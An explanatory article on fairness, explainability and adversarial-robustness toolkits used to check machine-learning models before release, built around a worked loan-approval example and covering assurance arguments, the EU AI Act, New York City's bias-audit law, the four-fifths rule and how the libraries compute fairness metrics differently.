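# Fairness, Explainability and Adversarial-Robustness Toolkits as Pre-Deployment Checks on Machine-Learning Models

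## What the toolkits are and what they are used to check

Fairness, explainability and adversarial-robustness toolkits are open-source libraries that compute standard measures of how a trained machine-learning model behaves. Fairness toolkits measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. Explainability toolkits estimate which inputs most affect its outputs, and robustness toolkits search for small, deliberate changes to an input that make it fail. Many also include methods for changing a model that scores poorly. Organisations run the toolkits before releasing a model, and some pass the results to customers, auditors or regulators as evidence that the model is fit to use.

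Researchers at universities and large technology companies wrote most of the well-known toolkits between 2016 and 2020, for models that do one narrow job such as labelling an image or judging a loan application. When a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans, regulators may ask who gets refused, refused applicants want reasons, and some applicants will try to manipulate their answers to get approved.

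### From an application form to a decision

The lender's model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, here "approve" and "refuse". It receives each application as a row of input facts, called features, which here are income, existing debt, years in the current job and missed payments. From these it computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the fairness toolkit of that name, distinguishes the score and the decision from the true outcome, which for the lender is whether the borrower repaid.

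The rule is normally a threshold, the score at or above which the output becomes a positive decision. Someone at the lender chooses it, often for business reasons unrelated to how the model works. If the lender raises it, fewer people get loans even though the model is unchanged. Public agencies often set a threshold without naming a number. An agency with room for only *k* people on a housing programme ranks everyone by score and takes the top *k*, so the threshold is the *k*th person's score and changes with the pool of applicants. Approval rates and error rates depend on both the model and the threshold, so nobody can reproduce them from the model alone.

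To build the model, the lender runs a learning algorithm over training data, which are records of past loans whose outcomes it knows. It keeps back other records, the test data, and compares the model's decisions on them with the true outcomes. The two sets must be kept separate because a model can do well on its training data simply by having memorised it. Toolkit results normally come from test data as well, so they describe the model on those particular records. A lender learns whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so its own records hold no true outcome for anyone it refused.

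Fairness checks need an additional data column for the protected attribute, which *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) defines as a characteristic, such as race or gender, that divides a population into the groups being compared. The paper notes that the choice of attribute depends on the application. The attribute does not have to be one of the model's features. A lender may leave gender out of its model and still need to know applicants' gender to find out whether the model refuses women more often than men.

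Few teams go through all this by hand each time. They build a pipeline, an automated sequence that prepares data and then trains, tests, releases and monitors a model. A toolkit check can sit in the pipeline as a release gate, an automated test that blocks a model whose result falls outside a set limit. Saleiro and colleagues want data scientists to audit candidate models before choosing one, and the client or policymaker to audit the chosen model before accepting it. They also want audits repeated periodically after that, because fairness can degrade while a model is in use. The lender has a further reason to repeat them, since each retraining produces a new model that earlier results don't describe.

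### What each check returns

A fairness check measures the gap in a model's results between groups. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure, disaggregated evaluation, which computes an ordinary performance measure, such as an error rate, separately for each group and compares the groups by a difference or a ratio. The paper addresses two kinds of harm. Allocation harms arise when a system hands out opportunities or resources, as the lender's does. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works less well for some people, as when image software makes more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The lender could compare how often it approves men and women, or how often it refuses men and women who would have repaid. The two measures can differ on which group is treated worse.

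An explainability check in most of these libraries returns a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. For one refused applicant, the list might show that missed payments lowered the score a lot and income raised it slightly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) sets out a scheme in which the applicant's score equals the sum of these contributions plus what the model would predict with none of the applicant's features known. Unlike a gap or an accuracy figure, the list has no obvious pass mark, so someone has to judge whether the model is relying on the right features.

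Robustness checks measure a model's accuracy under attack. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong, and the tester sets a limit on the size of the change in advance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within that limit. In practice, testers can only estimate this share, by attacking the model and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, prefer to measure the smallest change that fools the model, averaged over many inputs. Most of this work concerns images, where an attacker can change every pixel. A loan applicant has less freedom. She can restate her income or move a debt to another account, but she can't easily change her age.

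### The libraries and their makers

The three main fairness libraries all date from 2018. In May, the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy released Aequitas and Microsoft began Fairlearn. IBM Research followed with AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which its *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes as that year's summer project. Fairlearn has been governed independently of Microsoft since 2021.

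AIF360 was designed for breadth. Its first version brought together techniques from eight research papers, with more than 70 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Bellamy and colleagues included so many because the research literature already contained at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and no model can satisfy all of them at once. Aequitas is intended for policymakers as well as data scientists, and it offers a web application for people who do not write code. When both groups tried it before release, they complained that they could not tell which metrics suited their problem, so the team worked with policymakers on a "Fairness Tree" that leads from the kind of decision to a suitable measure. Fairlearn comes with extensive teaching material. Its maintainers hold that nobody can guarantee fairness or fully "de-bias" a system, and that the right conclusion is sometimes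 not to deploy it. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), IBM recommends AIF360, its own library, only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. That includes lending but excludes many other uses of machine learning.

LIME was the first of the explainability tools. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), at the University of Washington, introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to trust a single prediction and whether to deploy a model at all. It fits a simple, readable model to the complicated model's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained. A year later Lundberg and Lee, at the same university, showed that LIME and five other methods share one mathematical form, and proposed SHAP as the version with the best mathematical properties. The Linux Foundation,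 in its *AI Trust & Ethics Toolkits* collection, counted 4,657 contributors to SHAP in March 2025, against 696 for IBM's robustness library. Facebook's AI group built Captum for neural networks written in PyTorch, a popular programming framework. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, stress that it handles text, images, audio and video, and can attribute an output to a network's internal neurons as well as to its inputs.

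IBM's entry, AI Explainability 360, is more of a collection. It appeared in 2019 with eight methods, which Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, arranged in a taxonomy to help users choose, and it had ten by 2021. The title of that paper was the argument for the toolkit. A refused loan applicant wants to know what would reverse the decision, while a regulator wants to know how the whole system behaves and a developer where the model is unsure of itself. In a later paper, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe a large financial institution whose model-validation staff worked through the toolkit with four questions:

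- Which features matter most to the model in general?
- Which features drove this particular decision?
- What is the smallest change that would alter the decision?
- Do similar inputs get the same decision?

In the paper, LIME and SHAP are methods for answering only the second question. The third question, which the refused applicant is most likely to ask, needs a different method.

Robustness libraries began with a concern about poor testing. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that high accuracy under attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poorly implemented. CleverHans, from a group that included Pennsylvania State University and Google Brain, gave researchers shared reference versions of the attacks so that their results would be comparable. Foolbox, from the University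 of Tübingen, worked with more programming frameworks and tuned many attack settings automatically. RobustBench, by researchers at Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton, is a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable models. It ranks image classifiers under fixed rules, so it has no models like the lender's.

The lender would probably turn to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) lists support for neural networks and for logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are common choices for tabular data. ART also covers poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data instead of the model's input. This breadth is unusual. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) found 28 open-source robustness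 tools on GitHub, most of which concentrate on deep neural networks and on attacks that alter the input to a finished model.

The libraries share some code and methods. AI Explainability 360 takes its LIME and SHAP code from the original LIME and SHAP repositories. The OECD's *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* catalogue entry lists exponentiated gradient reduction, a bias-reduction algorithm that Fairlearn also offers. A team that gets the same answer from two toolkits may therefore have run the same method twice.

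IBM presented its three libraries as a set, giving ART the matching name "Adversarial Robustness 360" and describing "Trusted AI" tools for use across a model's life, from raw data to deployment. In June 2020 a technical committee of the LF AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's body for open-source AI, voted to accept all three. The foundation announced them as incubation projects that September in *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020). Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM about the donation, described work to integrate the toolkits into pipeline software such as Kubeflow, so that the checks would become part of ordinary machine-learning workflows. They also wrote that technology is only one part of making AI trustworthy, and that developers have to consider who uses a system and how it affects people.

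### Measuring, correcting and giving assurance

Bellamy and colleagues define a fairness metric as a measure of unwanted bias in data or models, and a bias mitigation algorithm as a procedure for reducing that bias. The two are easy to confuse when one library supplies both. A bias mitigation algorithm can alter the training data, constrain the training, or adjust the outputs of a finished model, for instance by giving each group its own threshold. For robustness, developers often use adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly.

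Computing an attribution does not change the model, so attributions have no real counterpart to this. The closest equivalent is to replace the model with one that people can read. IBM's researchers did so in a 2018 contest that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, ran on applications for home-equity credit. Their entry consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, and Arya and colleagues report that it took first place. Any correction produces a different model, so the lender has to measure the new model again, including the properties that the correction was not meant to change.

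Assurance means giving others justified confidence, through evidence and argument, that a system meets stated requirements. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the word to accountancy and describes a process that starts with measuring and continues with evaluating and communicating. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, describes an assurance case in *Annexe 5* as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. A toolkit can supply some of the evidence, but it cannot make the argument. Suppose the lender finds only a small gap between the approval rates of men and women, and wants to claim that the model does not put women at a disadvantage when they apply for personal loans. It has to argue that approval rates are the right thing to compare, that the test records resemble the people who will apply next year, and that staff will use the same threshold in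 practice.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, told readers that by benchmarking with CleverHans they could be sure their model was robust to the best known attacks. That claim relies heavily on one library's selection of attacks, and at best it held for the attacks known at the time. By contrast, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone, however good, is not enough when a system requires very high confidence. A loan model may not need as much confidence as an aircraft controller, but the lender still has to decide how much it needs.

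Heidari and Ghani (2026) see a different weakness, which is that few of the available resources examine both how an organisation built a system and how the system affects people. Ghani also co-authored Aequitas. Singapore's AI Verify, a government testing framework, at least combines technical tests with process checks. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, lists AIF360, Fairlearn, ART and SHAP among AI Verify's components. These toolkits are used in the technical tests, which cover fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight of its 11 principles, the framework relies on process checks alone. At the launch, Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information (2022) explained in *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* that AI Verify validates developers' claims about their systems and sets no ethical standards of its own.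 The ministry also said that AI Verify does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias.

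## Turning a requirement into a claim that can be tested

Suppose the lender's board asks for a loan model that is "fair and robust". That requirement can't be tested, because no measurement would count as failing it. To make it testable, the lender has to make seven choices before running a toolkit. The table shows these choices for one fairness claim, with invented figures.

| Choice | The lender's answer |
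|---|---|
| Population | Adults who apply online for a personal loan of up to €10,000 |
| Decision | Automatic approval or refusal at a threshold of 0.6 |
| Groups | Women and men, as applicants describe themselves |
| Harm | Women miss out on loans that they would have repaid |
| Measure | Men's approval rate minus women's |
| Tolerance | 6 percentage points |
| Conditions of use | Same form and threshold, no overrides by staff, a new test after each retraining |

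The claim is then that, among adults who apply online for a personal loan of up to €10,000, the model at a threshold of 0.6 approves women at a rate no more than 6 percentage points below men's. A fairness toolkit can check this in seconds, so most of the work is in choosing the terms of the claim, such as the population, the threshold and the allowed gap.

Approval rates are a poor measure of the harm in this case. The lender worries about refusing women who would have repaid, but it has no repayment records for anyone it refused, so it uses approval rates instead. Men might get more approvals because the men who apply have higher incomes, and approval rates could be equal even if the model refuses reliable women and approves unreliable ones. The lender can't remove these weaknesses, but it can record why it chose the measure despite them.

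A tolerance is easier to judge as a number of people than as percentage points. If 10,000 women apply in a year, a 6-point shortfall in their approval rate means 600 fewer of them get loans than would at the men's rate. The board should decide whether 600 is too many before anyone sees the test result, because people who set a limit afterwards can easily put it just above the gap they found.

"Robust" also has to be turned into a testable claim. The lender might claim that at least 95% of the applicants it rightly refuses would still be refused if they overstated their income by up to 10%. It also has to name the attack it used to look for exceptions, the library the attack came from and the computing effort it allowed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on image classifiers and found that one of the strongest performed far worse in ART than in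 another library, so the choice of library alone can make a model look more robust than it is.

### Claim, reasoning and evidence

An assurance argument connects a claim to evidence through stated reasoning. Suppose the lender's test data contain 2,200 recent applications from men and 1,800 from women. The model approves 1,320 of the men (60%) and 990 of the women (55%). The gap is 5 points, so the check passes.

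That result is evidence about 4,000 old applications. The lender wants to tell its board something broader, that the model will not put women at an unacceptable disadvantage next year. To get from one to the other it needs several further steps, each with its own evidence:

- **Approval rates are a reasonable measure of disadvantage for these loans.** The evidence might be a written comparison with other measures, reviewed by lending staff and a consumer group.
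- **The test records resemble next year's applicants.** The lender can compare incomes, ages and regions in the test data with those in the latest month's applications.
- **The live system uses the model and threshold that the lender tested.** Software records can show this.
- **A gap of up to 6 points is acceptable.** No toolkit can supply evidence for this. The board has to give its reasons and put its name to them.

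Setting the argument out this way shows a reviewer which parts she can challenge. She might accept the 5-point figure but point out that the test records predate an advertising campaign aimed at students. She might also object to the sample size, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 8 points, so the true gap could well exceed the tolerance. Either objection would leave the lender's claim unsupported, even though the toolkit's calculation is correct.

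### What the EU AI Act requires

If the lender operates in the European Union, the law will soon require some of this work. The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest testing and documentation duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Toolkits can help with only a few of the areas these duties cover. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, lists those areas as risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

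Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market or into use, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure its accuracy.

The article and the toolkits use "robustness" differently. In the article, it covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a form with a missing field, while adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data come under "cybersecurity". Robust accuracy measured with ART is therefore evidence mainly for the cybersecurity requirement. Article 10, on data, requires providers to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Neither article sets a numerical limit, so the lender still has to choose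 its own measure and tolerance.

These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed their start from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit, hiring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. If the lender's model is already in use by December 2027, the duties will apply only once the lender significantly changes the model's design.

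Under the same regulation's new Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may use "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin and health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. EU data-protection law otherwise tightly restricts the use of such data, which makes fairness testing difficult in practice. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Gender is not a special category, so the lender can compare men and women without this permission, but it would need the permission to compare ethnic groups.

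The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on any draft that did well in public consultation, a step they called exceptional and temporary.

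Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for the first harmonised standard, EN 18286. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, lists the standards closest to the toolkits, on cybersecurity and on bias, as still under development. In November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

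Even a finished bias standard may leave the lender with much of the same work. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* includes in the draft's scope bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system", so the lender would still have to write that specification.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City went further than the EU by specifying the statistic. Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. Since July 2023, these employers have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Each violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500.

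The city's rules require auditors to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of white men and 21% of Black women for interviews, and white men have the highest rate, the impact ratio for Black women is 21/30, or 0.70.

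Many tools produce scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone assessed. The auditor can do this without knowing each employer's threshold, but the measure can miss harm. A tool might put equal shares of men and women above the median but far more men than women in the top tenth, where an employer with few vacancies would hire.

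Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.70, or 0.40, and legally keep using the tool under that law, though the employer could still face claims under discrimination law. *Null Compliance* (2024) also criticises the scope of the audits, which measure only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender.

For that study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or exempt from it, and the study's title refers to this problem.

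In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the law's enforcement. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list poor handling of complaints, few proactive checks and inadequate review of the bias audits themselves. The department has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. The impact ratio is precise, but the public has learned little from it because so few employers have published one and the city rarely checked.

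### The four-fifths rule and disparate impact

The city's impact ratio comes from an older US rule that does set a limit. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule is part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Department of Labor and other agencies adopted to enforce employment law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reprints the rule's full paragraph, most of which is exceptions.

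A gap smaller than one-fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The lender's loan figures would raise this question if they were hiring figures. Their ratio is 55/60, or 0.92, which passes comfortably, but if men and women had equal chances, a gap that large would arise by luck in only about one in 700 samples of that size. The guidelines also allow agencies to discount larger gaps that rest on small numbers. For example, an employer that hires six of ten men and four of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.83.

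Under the wider legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. Watkins and her co-authors explain that to prove this in court, the person suing must choose a suitable comparison population, present statistical evidence of a disparity and show that the practice caused it. The employer can then argue that the practice is necessary to the business. In lending, a regulator may ask whether another model would have served the business well enough with less discrimination.

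Each stage involves judgement. If women complain about the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn, somebody has to decide whether to compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Statistical tests can also give conflicting results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's used a chi-square test and found one. According to Watkins and colleagues, courts give such tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and falling below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

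They trace the confusion to a 2015 computer-science paper that defined "disparate impact" as a ratio of 0.8 or less between two groups' rates of positive outcomes. The guidelines treat such a ratio only as evidence of disparate impact, and only in employment, but the paper made it the definition and applied it to every kind of decision. The paper also limited the comparison to two groups and used the majority group as the benchmark instead of the group with the highest rate.

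Changing the reference group can reverse a result. Suppose a model approves 50% of the largest ethnic group, 42% of a second group and 60% of a third. If the largest group is the reference, the other two groups' ratios are 0.84 and 1.20, both within the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that several toolkits treat as fair. The guidelines require comparison with the highest rate instead, which makes the second group's ratio 42/60, or 0.70, and the rule flags it.

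Which outcome is compared also matters. If a lender approves 96% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.94. But the lender refuses 4% of men and 10% of women, so it refuses women two and a half times as often.

Watkins and colleagues checked how the toolkits present the ratio, and counted downloads up to February 2022:

| Toolkit | Name for the ratio | Suggests an 80% limit? | Downloads |
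|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes, and for other measures too | 83,750 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | 178,736 |
| Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | No | 391,898 |

They criticized Aequitas most, because its documentation applied the 0.8 to 1.25 range to measures such as the false positive rate, a use the guidelines do not support. AI Fairness 360 named the ratio after the legal doctrine and used the 80% limit in a tutorial on medical spending, which is unrelated to hiring. They praised Fairlearn for its neutral name and for suggesting no limit. But they also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360 instead.

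The legal criticism seems right. A lender that reports "no disparate impact" because a toolkit returned a ratio of 0.92 has made a legal claim it can't support. It would do better to report the two approval rates and their ratio without the legal label. The rule's legal setting has also changed since 2022. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, although the employment statute still allows workers to sue over disparate impact.

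### The case for a fixed limit

The data scientist who went looking for a threshold had a real need, because somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and "it depends on the facts of the case" is not a usable release criterion. A simple ratio is easy to calculate because the lender only has to count who applied and who was approved, and doesn't need to know who would have repaid. That simplicity matters to regulators too. Watkins and her co-authors say that agencies with limited resources use the four-fifths rule outside court.

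A common measure also lets an employer choosing between two hiring tools compare their published impact ratios, provided the auditors used similar applicants. If vendors chose their own measures, each could pick the one that made its product look best.

The strongest reason to set a limit in advance is how organisations behave under pressure. When a team has spent a year on a model and the launch is next week, someone will find a reason, perhaps a good one, to accept a ratio of 0.74. If a limit is already in place, that person has to ask for an exception in writing, and a later reviewer can see who granted it. New York's law sets no such limit, so a poor impact ratio has no consequence beyond being published.

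A fixed limit creates a risk that developers will aim at the number. Watkins and colleagues warn that "debiasing" then comes to mean adjusting the data until the ratio passes, whether or not anyone is better off. The 1978 guidelines partly guard against this by using 80% to decide which cases deserve attention and allowing for evidence in both directions. The lender could use its 6-point tolerance in the same way. A larger gap would block the release until a named person had investigated, and a smaller one would still go to a reviewer if it was statistically significant, as the 5-point gap is.

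## Measuring group fairness

The lender's 5-point gap was a difference in approval rates only. A toolkit can make dozens of other comparisons from the same test records, and a model can pass some and fail others. Most of these measures combine the same four counts of right and wrong decisions.

Two of those counts depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender doesn't know. Suppose it lent to every applicant for a few months, recorded what the model would have decided, and waited to see who repaid. The table shows invented results for two groups of 1,000 applicants.

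| Model's decision and true outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, and the borrower repays (true positive, TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Approve, and the borrower defaults (false positive, FP) | 100 | 60 |
| Refuse, and the borrower repays (false negative, FN) | 100 | 60 |
| Refuse, and the borrower defaults (true negative, TN) | 400 | 640 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Four more rates follow from the counts:

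| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants approved | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| True positive rate (TPR): share of repayers approved | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of defaulters approved | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of approved applicants who repay | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.800 | 0.800 |

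Without the experiment, the lender could still calculate the selection rate and, once its loans fell due, the predictive value. It could not calculate the other two, because both depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### From rates to fairness measures

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. If a lender approves 50% of applicants in one group and 30% in another, it can report the gap as a difference, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, or as a ratio, 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The ratio fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8.

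Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, which are calculated only from people who would repay. The difference here is zero. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but these differ by 0.114. A library has to reduce the two gaps to one number. The equalized odds difference is usually the larger gap, 0.114. The average odds difference is the mean of the two signed gaps. Subtracting group A's rates from group B's gives (−0.114 + 0) / 2, or −0.057.

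Predictive parity means equal predictive values. Here 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups, so the difference is zero.

Suppose the lender accepts any gap of up to 0.1. Holistic AI's *Binary Classification*, the documentation of another open-source library, gives −0.1 to 0.1 as the "fair area" for equal opportunity and average odds, without a reason for the figure. The model then gets these results:

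| Measure | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity ratio | 0.600 | At least 0.8 | Fail |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0.1 | Pass |
| Equalized odds difference (larger gap) | 0.114 | 0.1 | Fail |
| Average odds difference (signed) | −0.057 | 0.1 either way | Pass |
| Predictive parity difference | 0 | 0.1 | Pass |

This model would fail a release gate that used the larger gap but pass one that used the average, even though both measures are meant to test equalized odds. The average is smaller only because it combines the 0.114 gap with a gap of zero.

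Calibration applies to the score rather than the decision. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines a score as well calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Calibration resembles predictive parity, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular threshold. Suppose approved applicants score either 0.9 or 0.6, and 90% and 60% of them repay, respectively, in both groups. If group A has 400 people at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, 84% of its approved applicants repay. If group B has 100 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.6, only 70% do. The rates differ because a larger share of group B's approved applicants have the lower score, nearer the threshold.

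Demographic parity is the easiest of these measures to satisfy with poor decisions. The lender could approve 500 people from group B at random. The approval rates would then match, but on average 350 of those people would default, giving group B a terrible repayment record. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* quotes a similar textbook warning about a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another at the same rate. By contrast, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve only the 500 repayers in group A and the 300 in group B, and would fail the four-fifths rule with the same ratio of 0.6.

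Overall rates can also hide the source of a gap. The Fairlearn guide describes graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men were more likely than women to get in. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Of 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. A lender that offers several kinds of loan could find the same pattern, so it should compare approval rates for each kind as well as overall.

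### How the libraries differ

AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas all compute these measures, but they make different choices about which groups to compare and how to combine the gaps.

| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Unprivileged group minus privileged group, or the ratio of the two | Highest rate minus lowest, or lowest divided by highest | Each group's rate divided by a reference group's |
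| Equalized odds | Separate functions for the larger gap, the signed average and the absolute average | Larger gap by default, absolute average on request | Both ratios must fall within the limits |
| More than two groups | User sorts them into two sides | Compares the extremes | Checks each against the reference group |
| Default result | A number | A number | A number and a verdict, with limits of 0.8 and 1.25 |

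In AIF360, the user chooses which group counts as privileged. Swapping the two groups turns −0.057 into +0.057, so a release gate that blocks only negative values would block the model under one choice and pass it under the other. The sign is still useful because it shows which group gets fewer approvals. Fairlearn's 0.114 has no sign, so a reviewer has to check the separate rates to see which group has the lower one.

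Opposite gaps cancel in the signed average, which is a more serious problem. A second model might treat group A as before but approve only 180 of group B's 300 repayers and 280 of its 700 defaulters. Group B's true positive rate would then be 0.6, which is 0.2 below group A's, and its false positive rate would be 0.4, which is 0.2 above. The model would reject repayers and approve defaulters at twice the rate in group B as in group A, yet AIF360's average odds difference would be zero. The approval ratio would be 0.46 / 0.50, or 0.92, so the model would also pass the four-fifths rule.

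According to AIF360's documentation, zero indicates "equality of odds", which is wrong for this model. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference*, an entry in a catalogue of assurance techniques, goes further and equates zero with "perfect fairness" under equalized odds. In April 2024 a user correctly complained in AIF360's *Issues*, the project's public list of reported problems, that the measure "is wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation". The signed average measures whether one group gets more approvals when repayers and defaulters are weighted equally, but it can't establish that error rates are equal.

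AIF360 also offers an absolute average, which drops the signs before averaging and gives 0.2 for the second model. This function is called "average absolute odds difference" in one AIF360 interface and "average odds error" in the other, which is designed to match scikit-learn. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents the investment company's Jurity library, defines "average odds" with the true positive rates subtracted in the opposite direction from AIF360's. Jurity's figure for the second model is therefore 0.2 in size, while AIF360's signed average is zero. A report that quotes an average odds figure needs to include the formula.

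Fairlearn's developers noticed the cancellation while discussing whether to add their own average. In *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support*, a public thread about the proposed code, one wrote that he was "very surprised" by it. Another advised looking at the two error rates separately, since a good result on one can offset a bad result on the other. The developers chose to average absolute gaps and kept the larger gap as the default.

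Fairlearn compares groups with each other by default, but a user can also set it to compare each group with everyone combined, which can change whether the lender's model passes. Across both groups, the first model approves 160 of 1,200 defaulters, a false positive rate of 0.133. Group A's rate is 0.067 above that, so the equalized odds difference falls from 0.114 to 0.067 and the model passes.

#### Reference groups and limits

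The libraries' results differ more when there is a third group. Suppose group C also has 1,000 applicants and the model approves 660 of them. If the lender lists both B and C as unprivileged, AIF360 pools them. Their combined approval rate is 960 / 2,000, or 48%, against 50% for group A, which gives a passing ratio of 0.96. Fairlearn compares the groups with the lowest and highest rates, B and C, and returns 0.30 / 0.66, or 0.45. Aequitas, with A as the reference, returns 0.60 for B and 1.32 for C and fails both. AIF360 users can avoid pooling by running a separate comparison for each group.

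Because Fairlearn uses extremes, one tiny group can determine the result. The guide's example has 18 people in three groups and an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible. That figure depends on a group in which only one person had a negative true outcome.

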